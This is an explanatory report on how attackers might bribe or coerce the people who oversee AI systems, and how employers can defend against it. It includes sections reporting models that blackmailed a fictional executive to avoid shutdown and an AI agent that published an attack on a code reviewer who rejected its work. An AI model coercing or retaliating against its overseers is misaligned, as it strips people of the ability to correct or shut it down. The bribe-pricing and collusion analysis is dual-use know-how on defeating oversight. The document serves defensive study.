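In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a campaign in which hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign, investigated it and banned the accounts. Three months earlier it had reported banning a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Both attackers lost access to Claude because Anthropic was monitoring its use, so both would have gained if a reviewer had dismissed the alerts.

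There is no sign that either of them approached Anthropic's staff, and they had cheaper options. The state hackers deceived the model about what it was doing, which costs nothing. Someone who loses an account can open another, or download a model whose weights are public and run it without reviewers. Bribing a reviewer makes sense only when these alternatives are clearly worse, which may happen as the leading models get harder to fool and pull further ahead of those with public weights.

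A state might also want what overseers know about a rival country's unreleased models. Iran's pressure on BBC Persian's staff suggests that some states could get this information by pressuring overseers.

The clearest proven case of an AI company's employee being offered outside benefits is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. According to the indictment, one of them had offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. A job offer isn't quite a bribe, but it can influence an employee in the same way. The case didn't involve a threat, and Ding wasn't an AI overseer.

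### RAND's 2024 scores for bribery and extortion

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, gives the most systematic estimate of what different attackers could do. Weights are the learned numbers that contain a model's abilities, and a thief who copies them can run the model without any oversight. The report lists 38 attack vectors and scores how feasible each one is for five classes of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%.

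| Attack vector | Amateurs | Professional opportunists | Crime syndicates or insiders | Major cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | Top institutions, top-priority operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an accomplice hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

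On these scores, bribery and extortion would probably fail for amateurs and most lone professionals but would probably work for a crime syndicate. Deception scores at least as high for every class of attacker and much higher for weak ones, which supports the view that most companies should worry about deception first. This is little reassurance for an oversight team whose likely attackers are syndicates or states, because for them bribery and extortion score nearly as high as deception.

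For these scores, the experts assumed an average technology company with only basic security, and an attacker who would use the method if they needed it to steal the weights. They counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the thief, even if more steps remained. Each score describes the most capable attackers in a class. A 4 for extortion therefore doesn't mean that most threatened employees would give in, or that syndicates often threaten AI staff.

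An attack that scores a 1 can still do harm. The scores apply to a single operation, and RAND points out that many attempts raise the chance that one will succeed. If ten amateurs each had an independent 10% chance, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time.

### What the experts' scores are worth

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six worked on information security for national security agencies, and only two specialised in insider threats. The experts proposed scores, commented on RAND's tentative figures and then discussed them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. RAND used these responses to estimate a rough centre of opinion rather than calculate an average. It disregarded any score that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as one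 implying that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done several times.

Expert opinions varied widely on human intelligence, the category that includes bribery and extortion, and less on ordinary hacking. A single figure of 4 does not show this disagreement, so a security team that uses it alone will make the estimate look much more certain than it is.

The scores may still contain information that outsiders can't get elsewhere. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If the experts' scores reflect those cases, the scores are a better guide than a count of news stories, though outsiders can't check them.

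A few of the scores look low today. RAND gave syndicates a 1 for getting an accomplice hired, but Intel 471 has since listed that as one of the ways criminals get insiders. The 1 for bribery by professional opportunists is also doubtful, now that brokers will find a corrupt employee for a buyer and some employees have allegedly taken $200 per photograph. These examples don't disprove the scores, because the scores are for stealing model weights, which is much harder than copying customer records.

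The scores probably understate the danger from a government that has legal power over the company. RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state acting in secret, and warned that companies would have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically. For example, the Russian agents who threatened Google's executive did not need to act in secret.

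### RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights

Two years later, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied RAND's method to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It identified 44 attack vectors in nine categories through expert consultations and a literature review. The participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at all five attacker levels, including amateurs.

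The 1s that bribery and extortion got in 2024 don't necessarily conflict with this, because the two studies asked about different things. The 2024 study was about weights, which fill terabytes and sit on guarded servers. The 2026 study was about insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note can be passed on in a brief conversation or a few lines of code. Their finding also groups human intelligence with other risks outside computing, and they single out employees who let something slip at a conference or over a drink, which an amateur could overhear without bribing anyone. So the 2026 ratings show that people are an easy route to this kind of information, but not that amateurs can bribe or threaten AI staff.

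The 2026 ratings are the better guide to leaks of alert rules or safety-test questions, which are easy to remember and repeat, much like an algorithmic insight. The study's main recommendation, to limit how many people know the whole of anything sensitive, also suits these leaks. The 2024 scores are closer to the case of an attacker who wants a reviewer to clear a particular alert, because the reviewer has to agree to do something wrong. The comparison is still loose, because an attacker who bribes an employee to steal model weights usually has further defences to get through, while one who bribes a reviewer may need only a click.

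### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the criminal complaint, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had hidden it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Meetings in the room often covered confidential research, strategy and dealings with government. Cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there.

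The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. No court has convicted him.

A former OpenAI engineer is accused of planting a bug in an office, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026). He allegedly replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until he fully owned the shares he had been promised. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets his wife and infant son used to leave the country after his arrest, CBS News reports. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles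 offered to pay his entire bond, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

Judge Alex Tse initially kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, but on 24 November he approved his release on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the judge as remarking that there was "no spy story" under discussion at that point. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered foreign agent.

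Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished. They say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. If so, most of the OpenAI recordings can't have come from a device that was in place for two days. Prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

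Prosecutors have since asked for him to go back into custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

Prosecutors have not alleged, in the charge or in the filings that the press has described, that anybody paid Alfozan to make recordings or threatened him. They have cited the job offer, the tickets and the bail money as reasons he might flee, not as a reward for the recordings. He was also an engineer rather than an overseer. The case therefore can't count as an example of bribery or coercion, though new charges could change that.

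The beginning of a bribe would be hard to spot. Skilled AI staff often get job offers, some from people with ties to foreign governments, and accepting one is normally legal. An employer that treated every offer as an attack would have to investigate much of its staff. It might be more workable to ask overseers to report offers that come with a request for information or a favour.

### Pressure from the overseer's own employer

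An AI company can pressure its overseers more easily than any outsider can, because it controls their pay, access and careers. It may also have a motive, since one bad test result can delay a release it has spent heavily on.

An executive who reads an evaluator's warning and openly decides to release the model anyway is exercising ordinary management, and the warning stays on file. If the executive instead threatens to fire the evaluator unless the warning is removed, that is coercion. It counts as a threat on Nozick's test because people who report honestly normally keep their jobs. Coercion is worse for everyone who relies on the evaluator's report, such as the board or a regulator, because they never learn of the disagreement.

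Shares can have a similar effect without anyone making a threat. An evaluator whose unvested stock is worth more than several years' salary has a personal interest in the company's models passing their tests, because the stock may lose value if a failed test hurts the company and is forfeited if the evaluator is dismissed. But the stock also makes an outsider's bribe less tempting, since an employee who is caught has more to lose, so companies shouldn't simply stop paying overseers in shares. They could, however, avoid tying an evaluator's bonus to a launch.

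OpenAI has used equity as leverage over its staff. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI dropped the provision. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it could still have kept people quiet.

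In the most serious recent dispute, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

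The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An AI company has good reason to enforce its rules on sensitive information, since safety staff know things that a hostile state would pay for. OpenAI announced the dismissals on the day the FBI arrested Alfozan. There is no sign of a connection, but OpenAI must have been unusually worried about leaks by then. However, a company can also use a rule against sharing information as a pretext for punishing someone it finds inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing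 what the researchers shared and what their managers had allowed.

Even on the researchers' account, this doesn't clearly fit the definition of coercion. They don't appear to claim that anyone threatened them to make them change a particular finding. Their complaint is closer to one of retaliation, which also affects the colleagues who remain. Those colleagues may become more cautious whether or not the dismissals were fair, because they can't see the evidence either. If they stop talking freely to an outside evaluator, the evaluator will know less about the company's models, even if no one threatens the evaluator. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help both sides, since employees would then know which conversations are permitted and which count as leaks.

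California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large AI developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a serious danger. It doesn't cover every disagreement, and it doesn't protect outside evaluators because they aren't employees.

### Models that blackmailed a fictional executive

An AI system might also try to coerce the people who oversee it. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tested this in *Agentic Misalignment*. They gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email and let them send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the model had instructions to promote American competitiveness. It then read that the company was changing direction and that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Other emails showed that the executive was having an affair.

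The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted how often the model threatened to expose the executive. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The executive could switch the model off, so threatening him was an attempt to coerce an overseer, although no real person was involved.

Lynch and colleagues then changed the scenario to see what caused the blackmail. Some models still blackmailed him when only one pressure was present, either the conflict over goals or the planned replacement. None did when both were removed. Instructions not to harm people or exploit personal information reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

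Critics object that the scenario is contrived. The secret, the deadline and the executive's address all arrive in a short series of emails, and the researchers deliberately left the model with few other ways to protect its goal. A language model trained on fiction may simply be continuing a story. The researchers acknowledged much of this, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticises research on scheming models more generally for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper controls and describing models as if they had human motives.

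When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This is evidence against the objection that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction. It doesn't prove that the model would behave this way at a real company, because a model's stated belief may not be what drives its behaviour.

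The objections are good reasons not to treat 96% as a forecast, but weaker reasons to ignore the experiment. An executive who receives a blackmail email has the same problem whether the model was acting to avoid shutdown or imitating a thriller. A company can also accidentally recreate the experiment's conditions by letting a model read the private messages of the people who decide whether to shut it down.

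The models in the experiment are now old, and later results are more encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. Training that explained why an action was right or wrong worked better than training on situations much like the test, which helped surprisingly little. This suggests that the models learned more than to avoid one famous scenario. But the scenario is now widely described online, so a new model may recognise it, and a perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be on an unfamiliar test.

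Another Anthropic study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), examined the internals of an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar scenario. Artificially strengthening the model's internal representation of desperation made it blackmail more often, and strengthening calm had the opposite effect. A company might be able to monitor the desperation representation as a warning sign, although nobody has shown that this would work in everyday use.

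Changing the model's surroundings can help too. Francesca Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, borrowed methods that employers use on human insiders and tried them on ten models. Without any measures, the models blackmailed the executive in an average of 38.73% of runs. When they could refer the problem to an independent reviewer who was guaranteed to pause the shutdown, the rate fell to 1.21%. Similarly, a frightened employee is less likely to do something desperate if there is somebody to turn to. However, an overseer who must pause whenever the model objects has given up some control.

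### An AI agent's attack on a volunteer reviewer

At least one incident has happened outside the laboratory. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews code for the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an AI agent. The agent researched him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's anonymous operator later said they had not told it to attack him, but outsiders can't easily check this.

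Shambaugh didn't change his decision. The post punished him rather than threatened him, and he was reviewing code rather than overseeing the agent. But he could refuse something the agent was trying to do, and the agent tried to make refusing unpleasant. A reviewer who expected the same treatment might approve the next contribution. No comparable case of an AI system bribing someone seems to be on record, though an agent with email and a payment account would have the means.

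### Criminals who use AI to find targets

A person who uses AI to plan a bribe or a threat is a different problem from a model that acts on its own. Better training may stop one company's model from blackmailing its overseers, but a criminal can switch to another company's model or run one without safeguards. The motive is also the criminal's, so the system the overseers are watching may behave normally.

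AI could help attackers most with research, such as finding the home addresses and relatives' names that Octo Tempest's callers used. In a study of automated phishing, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found that an AI system could collect accurate and useful information about 88% of the people it looked up. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues matched anonymous online accounts to their owners or to other accounts by the same person. Their best method found up to 68% of the true matches when 90% of the matches it reported were correct. An overseer who has complained about debts or discussed an affair under a pseudonym may therefore be easier to identify than they think.

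Blackmailers may not need a real secret, because an employee can fear that colleagues or relatives will believe fabricated evidence. The FBI warned in 2023 that criminals were turning ordinary photographs into fake sexual images and demanding money to keep them private.

None of this work involved AI overseers, and there is no confirmed case of a criminal using AI to choose one to bribe or threaten. But the work does weaken one reason for thinking these attacks must stay rare, that an attacker has to study people one at a time. An attacker could now search a whole team for its most indebted or exposed member with little extra effort. They would still have to approach that person with a credible bribe or threat, and the person could report it.

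## Estimating the cost of corrupting a reviewer and the effect of requiring two

An attacker who has found the most indebted of six reviewers still has to offer that person enough money. The amount needed depends partly on things the employer controls, and a simple rule from economics shows roughly how. Nobody has measured these figures for AI reviewers, so the dollar amounts and probabilities used for them here are illustrative.

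### The price of one reviewer

Suppose a reviewer cares only about money, and an attacker offers a bribe B to clear one alert. A reviewer who refuses is no better or worse off. One who accepts gains B but has a chance p of getting caught and losing L, which includes lost earnings, fines and anything else the reviewer would pay to avoid. The expected gain is B − p × L, so the reviewer accepts when

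B > p × L.

The economists Becker and Stigler used a fuller version of this reasoning to propose paying law enforcers more and monitoring their work.

Suppose L is $400,000, as it could be for a reviewer who earns $50,000 a year more than they could elsewhere and expects to stay for eight years. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the reviewer's price is $40,000. If the employer raises that chance to 25%, for instance by rechecking more of the alerts that reviewers clear, the price rises to $100,000.

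The employer could also reach $100,000 by leaving p at 10% and raising L to $1 million. But that would mean promising each reviewer another $600,000 in future pay, or $3.6 million for all six, so extra checking is probably cheaper. In the Becker and Stigler model, the employer can recover the cost of high wages by charging new staff an entrance fee. Few reviewers would pay one, but shares they forfeit on dismissal have a similar effect.

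The rule assumes that a reviewer who gets caught keeps the bribe. If a court confiscates it, the price becomes p × L / (1 − p), which is about $44,000 when p is 10% and $133,000 when p is 25%. Confiscation therefore adds little to the price when detection is unlikely.

A second bribe is cheaper than the first, because the reviewer can lose the job only once. If each corrupt act separately has a 10% chance of detection and the penalty is the same for ten bribes as for one, the second adds $36,000 to the reviewer's expected loss and the tenth only about $15,500. An attacker who has already corrupted a reviewer therefore has a reason to bribe the same reviewer again rather than risk approaching a colleague.

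A price of $100,000 would deter a small-time fraudster who wants a banned account restored, but not a government or a gang like the one that stole about $97 million from a single client of C&M Software. The rule is more useful for comparing defences than for deciding whether a team is safe.

### Conscience, debt and job insecurity

Most people weigh their conscience as well as the expected gain or loss when offered a bribe. We can include this by adding a term, c, for the extra money the reviewer would need to overcome their moral objections, so that they accept only when B > p × L + c. For some people no amount would be enough. The Tesla employee who turned down $1 million may have been one of them, although fear of prison would also explain the refusal. The value of c also depends on the request, and is probably small for ignoring an alert that looks fairly harmless.

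Debt can lower or raise the price of bribing a reviewer. A reviewer who owes $30,000 to a violent lender will value the first $30,000 of a bribe at far more than its face value, which lowers the price. But losing the job would also be worse for someone in debt, which raises L. The first effect is probably stronger when the debt is urgent, because the reviewer is certain to face the lender this month but might never be dismissed.

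Job insecurity lowers L more simply. A contractor with three months left has little future pay to lose, and announcing layoffs reduces the bribe needed to corrupt anyone who expects to lose their job. A criminal penalty would keep L above zero if the reviewer believed prosecution was likely.

Some field evidence suggests that people protect a job they expect to profit from. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, studied a wage increase for workers in India's employment guarantee scheme. Officials stole from the scheme partly by claiming wages for work nobody had done, so a higher wage gave them more to steal. It also gave them more future theft to lose if they were caught, which reduced the wage increase's total effect on theft by roughly 64%. The L that restrains a corrupt reviewer may therefore include the bribes they hope to take later.

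Finally, p is the reviewer's own estimate of the chance of being caught. An employer that secretly rechecks a quarter of all cleared alerts may catch more people, but it won't raise the bribe needed to corrupt a reviewer who thinks nobody checks.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

The best test of whether a higher p reduces corruption is a randomised experiment in Java, reported in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007). It covered 608 villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

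To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug core samples from the finished roads, estimated how much sand, rock and gravel had gone into them, and checked local prices and wages. They then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material is lost even without theft, such as sand that blows off the truck, so they also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

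In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing. In villages that expected an audit, 19.2% was missing, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Olken included culverts, retaining walls and other small works, the figures were 29.1% and 19.9%, and the difference was significant. One analysis of the road figures alone found a smaller drop of 4.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections, since villages that had an extra audit during construction did no better than those audited only afterwards.

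Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Some of this may be measurement error. Another possible reason is that p in the bribe-price rule is the chance of punishment, which an audit doesn't guarantee. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but it was mostly faulty paperwork, such as missing receipts, that would not have convicted anyone. The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report. Olken estimates that missing spending would fall to about 6% in those villages. Raising p and raising L each seem to make the other more effective, as expected if the price is their product.

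The audits also made relatives of the project's head 14 percentage points more likely to work on the project. The auditors didn't check who was hired, and Olken thinks officials may have replaced theft with nepotism, though he doesn't regard this as proven. Similarly, an AI company that rechecks cleared alerts could push a corrupt reviewer towards selling the alert criteria, which rechecks wouldn't reveal.

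Even so, Olken concludes that the audits were worth their cost. Encouraging villagers to attend meetings and question the officials did much less. It reduced the theft of wages, which villagers wanted for themselves, but not the theft of materials, which made up most of the spending.

### Pay and monitoring in Buenos Aires hospitals

Evidence on L comes from a crackdown on corruption in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires in 1996 and 1997. Each of the city's 33 hospitals had its own purchasing manager, and some paid about ten times as much as others for the same alcohol or disposable needles. The city began collecting the prices in August 1996 and began sending the managers comparisons in October.

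Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, found that prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10% below their starting level. Savedoff (2008), in *The impact of information and accountability on hospital procurement corruption*, points out that prices had already fallen in September, before any manager saw a comparison. This suggests that the initial drop didn't happen simply because honest managers learned where to find cheaper needles. Savedoff thinks prices later rose because managers noticed that nobody had suffered for overpaying.

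The managers earned about $1,295 a month, roughly $375 more than they could have earned elsewhere, according to U4's *Pay for honesty?* (2008). Over ten years that premium totals $45,000, a reasonable value for L. Yet the city never dismissed, disciplined or even investigated a manager while it was collecting the prices. If a manager thought the chance of dismissal was 1%, the premium would raise the price of a bribe by only $450. It is therefore unsurprising that an earlier study, Mera, Weinschelbaum and Schargrodsky (2000), in *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina*, found no sign that better-paid managers bought at lower prices.

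Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that the effect of pay varied with the phase of the crackdown. Pay made no difference at the start, when managers could expect the closest monitoring. In the last phase, when monitoring was at an intermediate level, hospitals that paid their managers 10% more got prices at least 2% lower. Higher pay can deter managers when monitoring is intermediate. If monitoring is strict enough to deter nearly everyone, higher pay has almost nobody left to deter, even though p × L implies that pay should matter most when p is highest. If there is no monitoring, managers have no reason to fear losing their pay.

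This was not a randomised experiment, and high prices are only an indirect sign of bribes. Higher pay can even go with more corruption. U4 describes a study of Venezuelan hospitals in which better-paid purchasing managers paid more for supplies, perhaps because hospital directors were giving them both good salaries and a share of the kickbacks. For an AI company, the lesson is probably to start checking reviewers' decisions before raising their pay to discourage bribery.

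### Requiring two reviewers to clear an alert

In the running example, any of the six reviewers can clear an alert alone. Suppose the company requires two of them to approve before a serious alert closes. The attacker must then bribe two people, and anyone the attacker approaches might report the attempt.

Say that each person approached accepts with probability a, reports the offer with probability r, and otherwise refuses and keeps quiet. A quiet refusal costs the attacker nothing but time, since they can move on to the next reviewer. Only acceptances and reports change anything, and acceptances make up a/(a + r) of these. That fraction is the chance of winning one person before anyone reports. The attacker has to repeat this success for each further person, so the chance of winning k people is at most

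(a/(a + r))^k.

With a = 0.2 and r = 0.3, this gives 40% for one person and 16% for two.

| Chance that a person reports (a = 0.2) | Attacker wins one person | Attacker wins two people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 25% | About 6% |
| 0.8 (everyone who refuses also reports) | 20% | 4% |

In this example, requiring a second approver helps more than any improvement in reporting could alone. Even if everyone who refused a bribe also reported it, the attacker would still corrupt one reviewer 20% of the time. But the two measures work well together, and the company should want both.

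The formula gives a maximum because it assumes the attacker never runs out of people to ask. With only six reviewers, the chances are about 39% and 14%.

Its other assumptions matter more. It gives everyone the same a and r, but a competent attacker would start with the person most likely to accept. It assumes that a report ends the attack, which is true only if somebody takes the report seriously and finds anyone already bribed. It also assumes that people who accept don't later change their minds and confess. If the attacker can return after each failure with a new intermediary, a 16% chance per attempt becomes about 50% over four attempts. The most important assumption is that one reviewer's answer has no effect on another's.

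Experimental evidence suggests that people offer fewer bribes when they might be reported. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, had 2,506 people in nine countries play a game in which an investor could bribe an official at the expense of a third person. In some versions, a monitor could pay 5 points to report the investor, with a 50% chance of a 20-point fine. Investors offered bribes much less often when there was a monitor because they expected to be reported, even though a selfish monitor would never pay to report them. They were bad at guessing who would report, fearing German monitors most although American monitors reported more. The monitor was a bystander rather than the person offered the bribe, so the game doesn't provide a value for r. It does suggest that a company should let outsiders know that its reviewers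 report offers.

A second approver would also catch honest mistakes. The six reviewers see 240 serious alerts a month between them and miss about 24. If two people judged each alert independently and each missed one in ten, they would both miss only one in a hundred, or 2.4 a month. But every clearance would need two readers, so unless the company hired more staff, the reviewers would have less time for each alert and might miss more than one in ten.

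### Friends, managers and collusion

Suppose the first reviewer accepts a bribe and then recruits a friend on the team. The friend might accept with probability 0.5 and report with probability only 0.1, because reporting would get the first reviewer sacked. The chance of corrupting the friend is then 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and the chance of corrupting both is 33% rather than 16%. Requiring a second reviewer has doubled the company's work of clearing alerts but barely reduced the attacker's chance of success from the original 40%.

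A shared manager can remove the protection completely. If the manager can tell both reviewers to clear an alert, or can choose who reviews it, the attacker needs to bribe only the manager, so k is back to one even though the company's log still has two names in it.

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, considers an employer, a worker and a supervisor who reports on the worker. In one example, the supervisor is an engineer who samples the worker's output for faulty pieces. If the employer can see every payment, it can easily get an honest report by paying the engineer a fixed salary whatever the report contains, so that the engineer has no reason to lie.

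But a fixed salary gives the engineer no reason to tell the truth either. If the worker can secretly offer something in return, the two do best by hiding the faults and sharing the benefit. In Tirole's extreme case, where the employer has no other evidence of quality, the employer would do better not to hire an engineer at all. What the worker offers needn't be money, and Tirole thinks it usually isn't. Two reviewers who routinely approve each other's decisions so that both can go home on time have already made this kind of deal before any attacker approaches them.

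Tirole also argues that long relationships help people keep such deals, and that this may be why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around. An AI company could similarly change who works with whom, but it would lose some of the benefits of experienced pairs, including their ability to notice when a colleague is behaving strangely.

The second reviewer may not need to lie. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport what they found from paying them to stop looking. A reviewer who takes money to approve whatever a colleague has cleared, without opening it, never learns what they helped to hide. They may find this easier to live with than misreporting, so they could accept a smaller bribe for it.

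Laboratory experiments give a more serious reason for doubt. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) compared officials who decided alone with pairs who decided together. A briber could send an official money, and the official could return the favour at a large cost to the public. In the pairs, both officials had to agree to the corrupt choice. They first chose separately, then saw each other's choice and could change their own. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages, and if they did not reach agreement, the honest choice took effect.

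An honest official therefore had a veto, yet corruption rose, when it should have fallen if the two had decided independently. The officials' messages suggest two reasons. Arguments about profit dominated the discussions and displaced concern for the public, and pairs were better than individuals at working out that returning favours would bring more bribes in later rounds. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found more corruption in groups than in individuals, using participants in China and Germany. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, found that requiring two people on the briber's side to agree made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

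These results suggest that how reviewers decide together matters as much as how many there are. Two reviewers who meet to discuss an alert are closer to Schikora's pairs than to the formula. But the results don't show that a company should let reviewers clear alerts alone, because Schikora's officials couldn't report each other, had no careers at risk, and were given a private chat where they could persuade each other.

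It is better for the software to choose the second reviewer at random and hide the first reviewer's decision until both have answered. Suppose the attacker has bribed two of the six reviewers. One of them picks the right alert from the queue, but the software has only a one in five chance of assigning the other. If it assigns an honest reviewer who spots the problem, the disagreement goes on record. The second reviewer should also answer to a different manager, which may be difficult in a team of six.

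### Why the bribe price doesn't work for threats

A threatened reviewer compares two losses rather than weighing a payment against the risk of dismissal. If H is the harm the attacker threatens and q is the chance the attacker would carry it out, a reviewer who cared only about outcomes would comply when q × H exceeds p × L. When H is the death of a child, no salary or penalty an employer could decently set will be larger. Raising L may even do harm, because a reviewer who has already given in then has more to lose by admitting it.

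An attacker spends less on a successful threat than on a successful bribe, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. The attacker mainly has to prepare the threat and risk prison, and neither the preparation nor the risk depends on the reviewer's pay. So an employer can't add up the bribes its reviewers would accept and treat the total as a measure of its protection against coercion.

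The rule can fail quickly when an attacker blackmails a reviewer over an earlier bribe. A reviewer who took $40,000 in March accepted a 10% chance of losing $400,000. If the attacker returns in June and threatens to expose them, a reviewer who refuses will almost certainly lose the $400,000, so they may clear the next alert without being paid.

The two-person calculation is easier to adapt to threats, using different numbers. If 60% of threatened people complied and 20% reported, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time against one reviewer and 56% against two. Requiring a second reviewer would therefore help much less against threats than against bribery. A gang can also threaten two people at once, as the Northern Bank robbery shows.

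## Preparing oversight staff and responding to an approach or a threat

A second reviewer protects much less against threats than against bribes, so an employer also has to prepare reviewers and decide in advance what to do when one of them reports an offer or a threat. It makes sense to start by changing the work so that nobody can clear an alert alone. That gives the company some protection whether a reviewer is greedy, frightened or just tired, while vetting and training help only if they reach the right person in time.

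### Published recommendations

Ditz and colleagues rely mainly on training, which they expect to counter deception, coercion and bribery. They also recommend transparency, meaning information about a system's components, training data and development. This information helps people find tampered software, but it wouldn't show that a reviewer had taken a bribe. They call their list of measures a minimal set and leave how well it works to future research.

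RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights describes five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker and each including everything in the levels below. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale for algorithmic insights and add measures of their own.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Staff measures for weights (RAND) | Additions for insights (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) |
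| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | Regular security training and phishing drills | Protection for whistleblowers, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Background checks, repeated screening, training on how to recognise an approach | Spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Leading states' standard operations | Stricter insider-threat programme, occasional integrity tests | Disclosure of risky relationships, job rotation, compulsory holidays, travel limits |
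| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Guards and counterintelligence support for key staff | Staff from one national clearance system, no remote work, possibly on-site housing |

Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. An oversight team should therefore aim for at least level 3.

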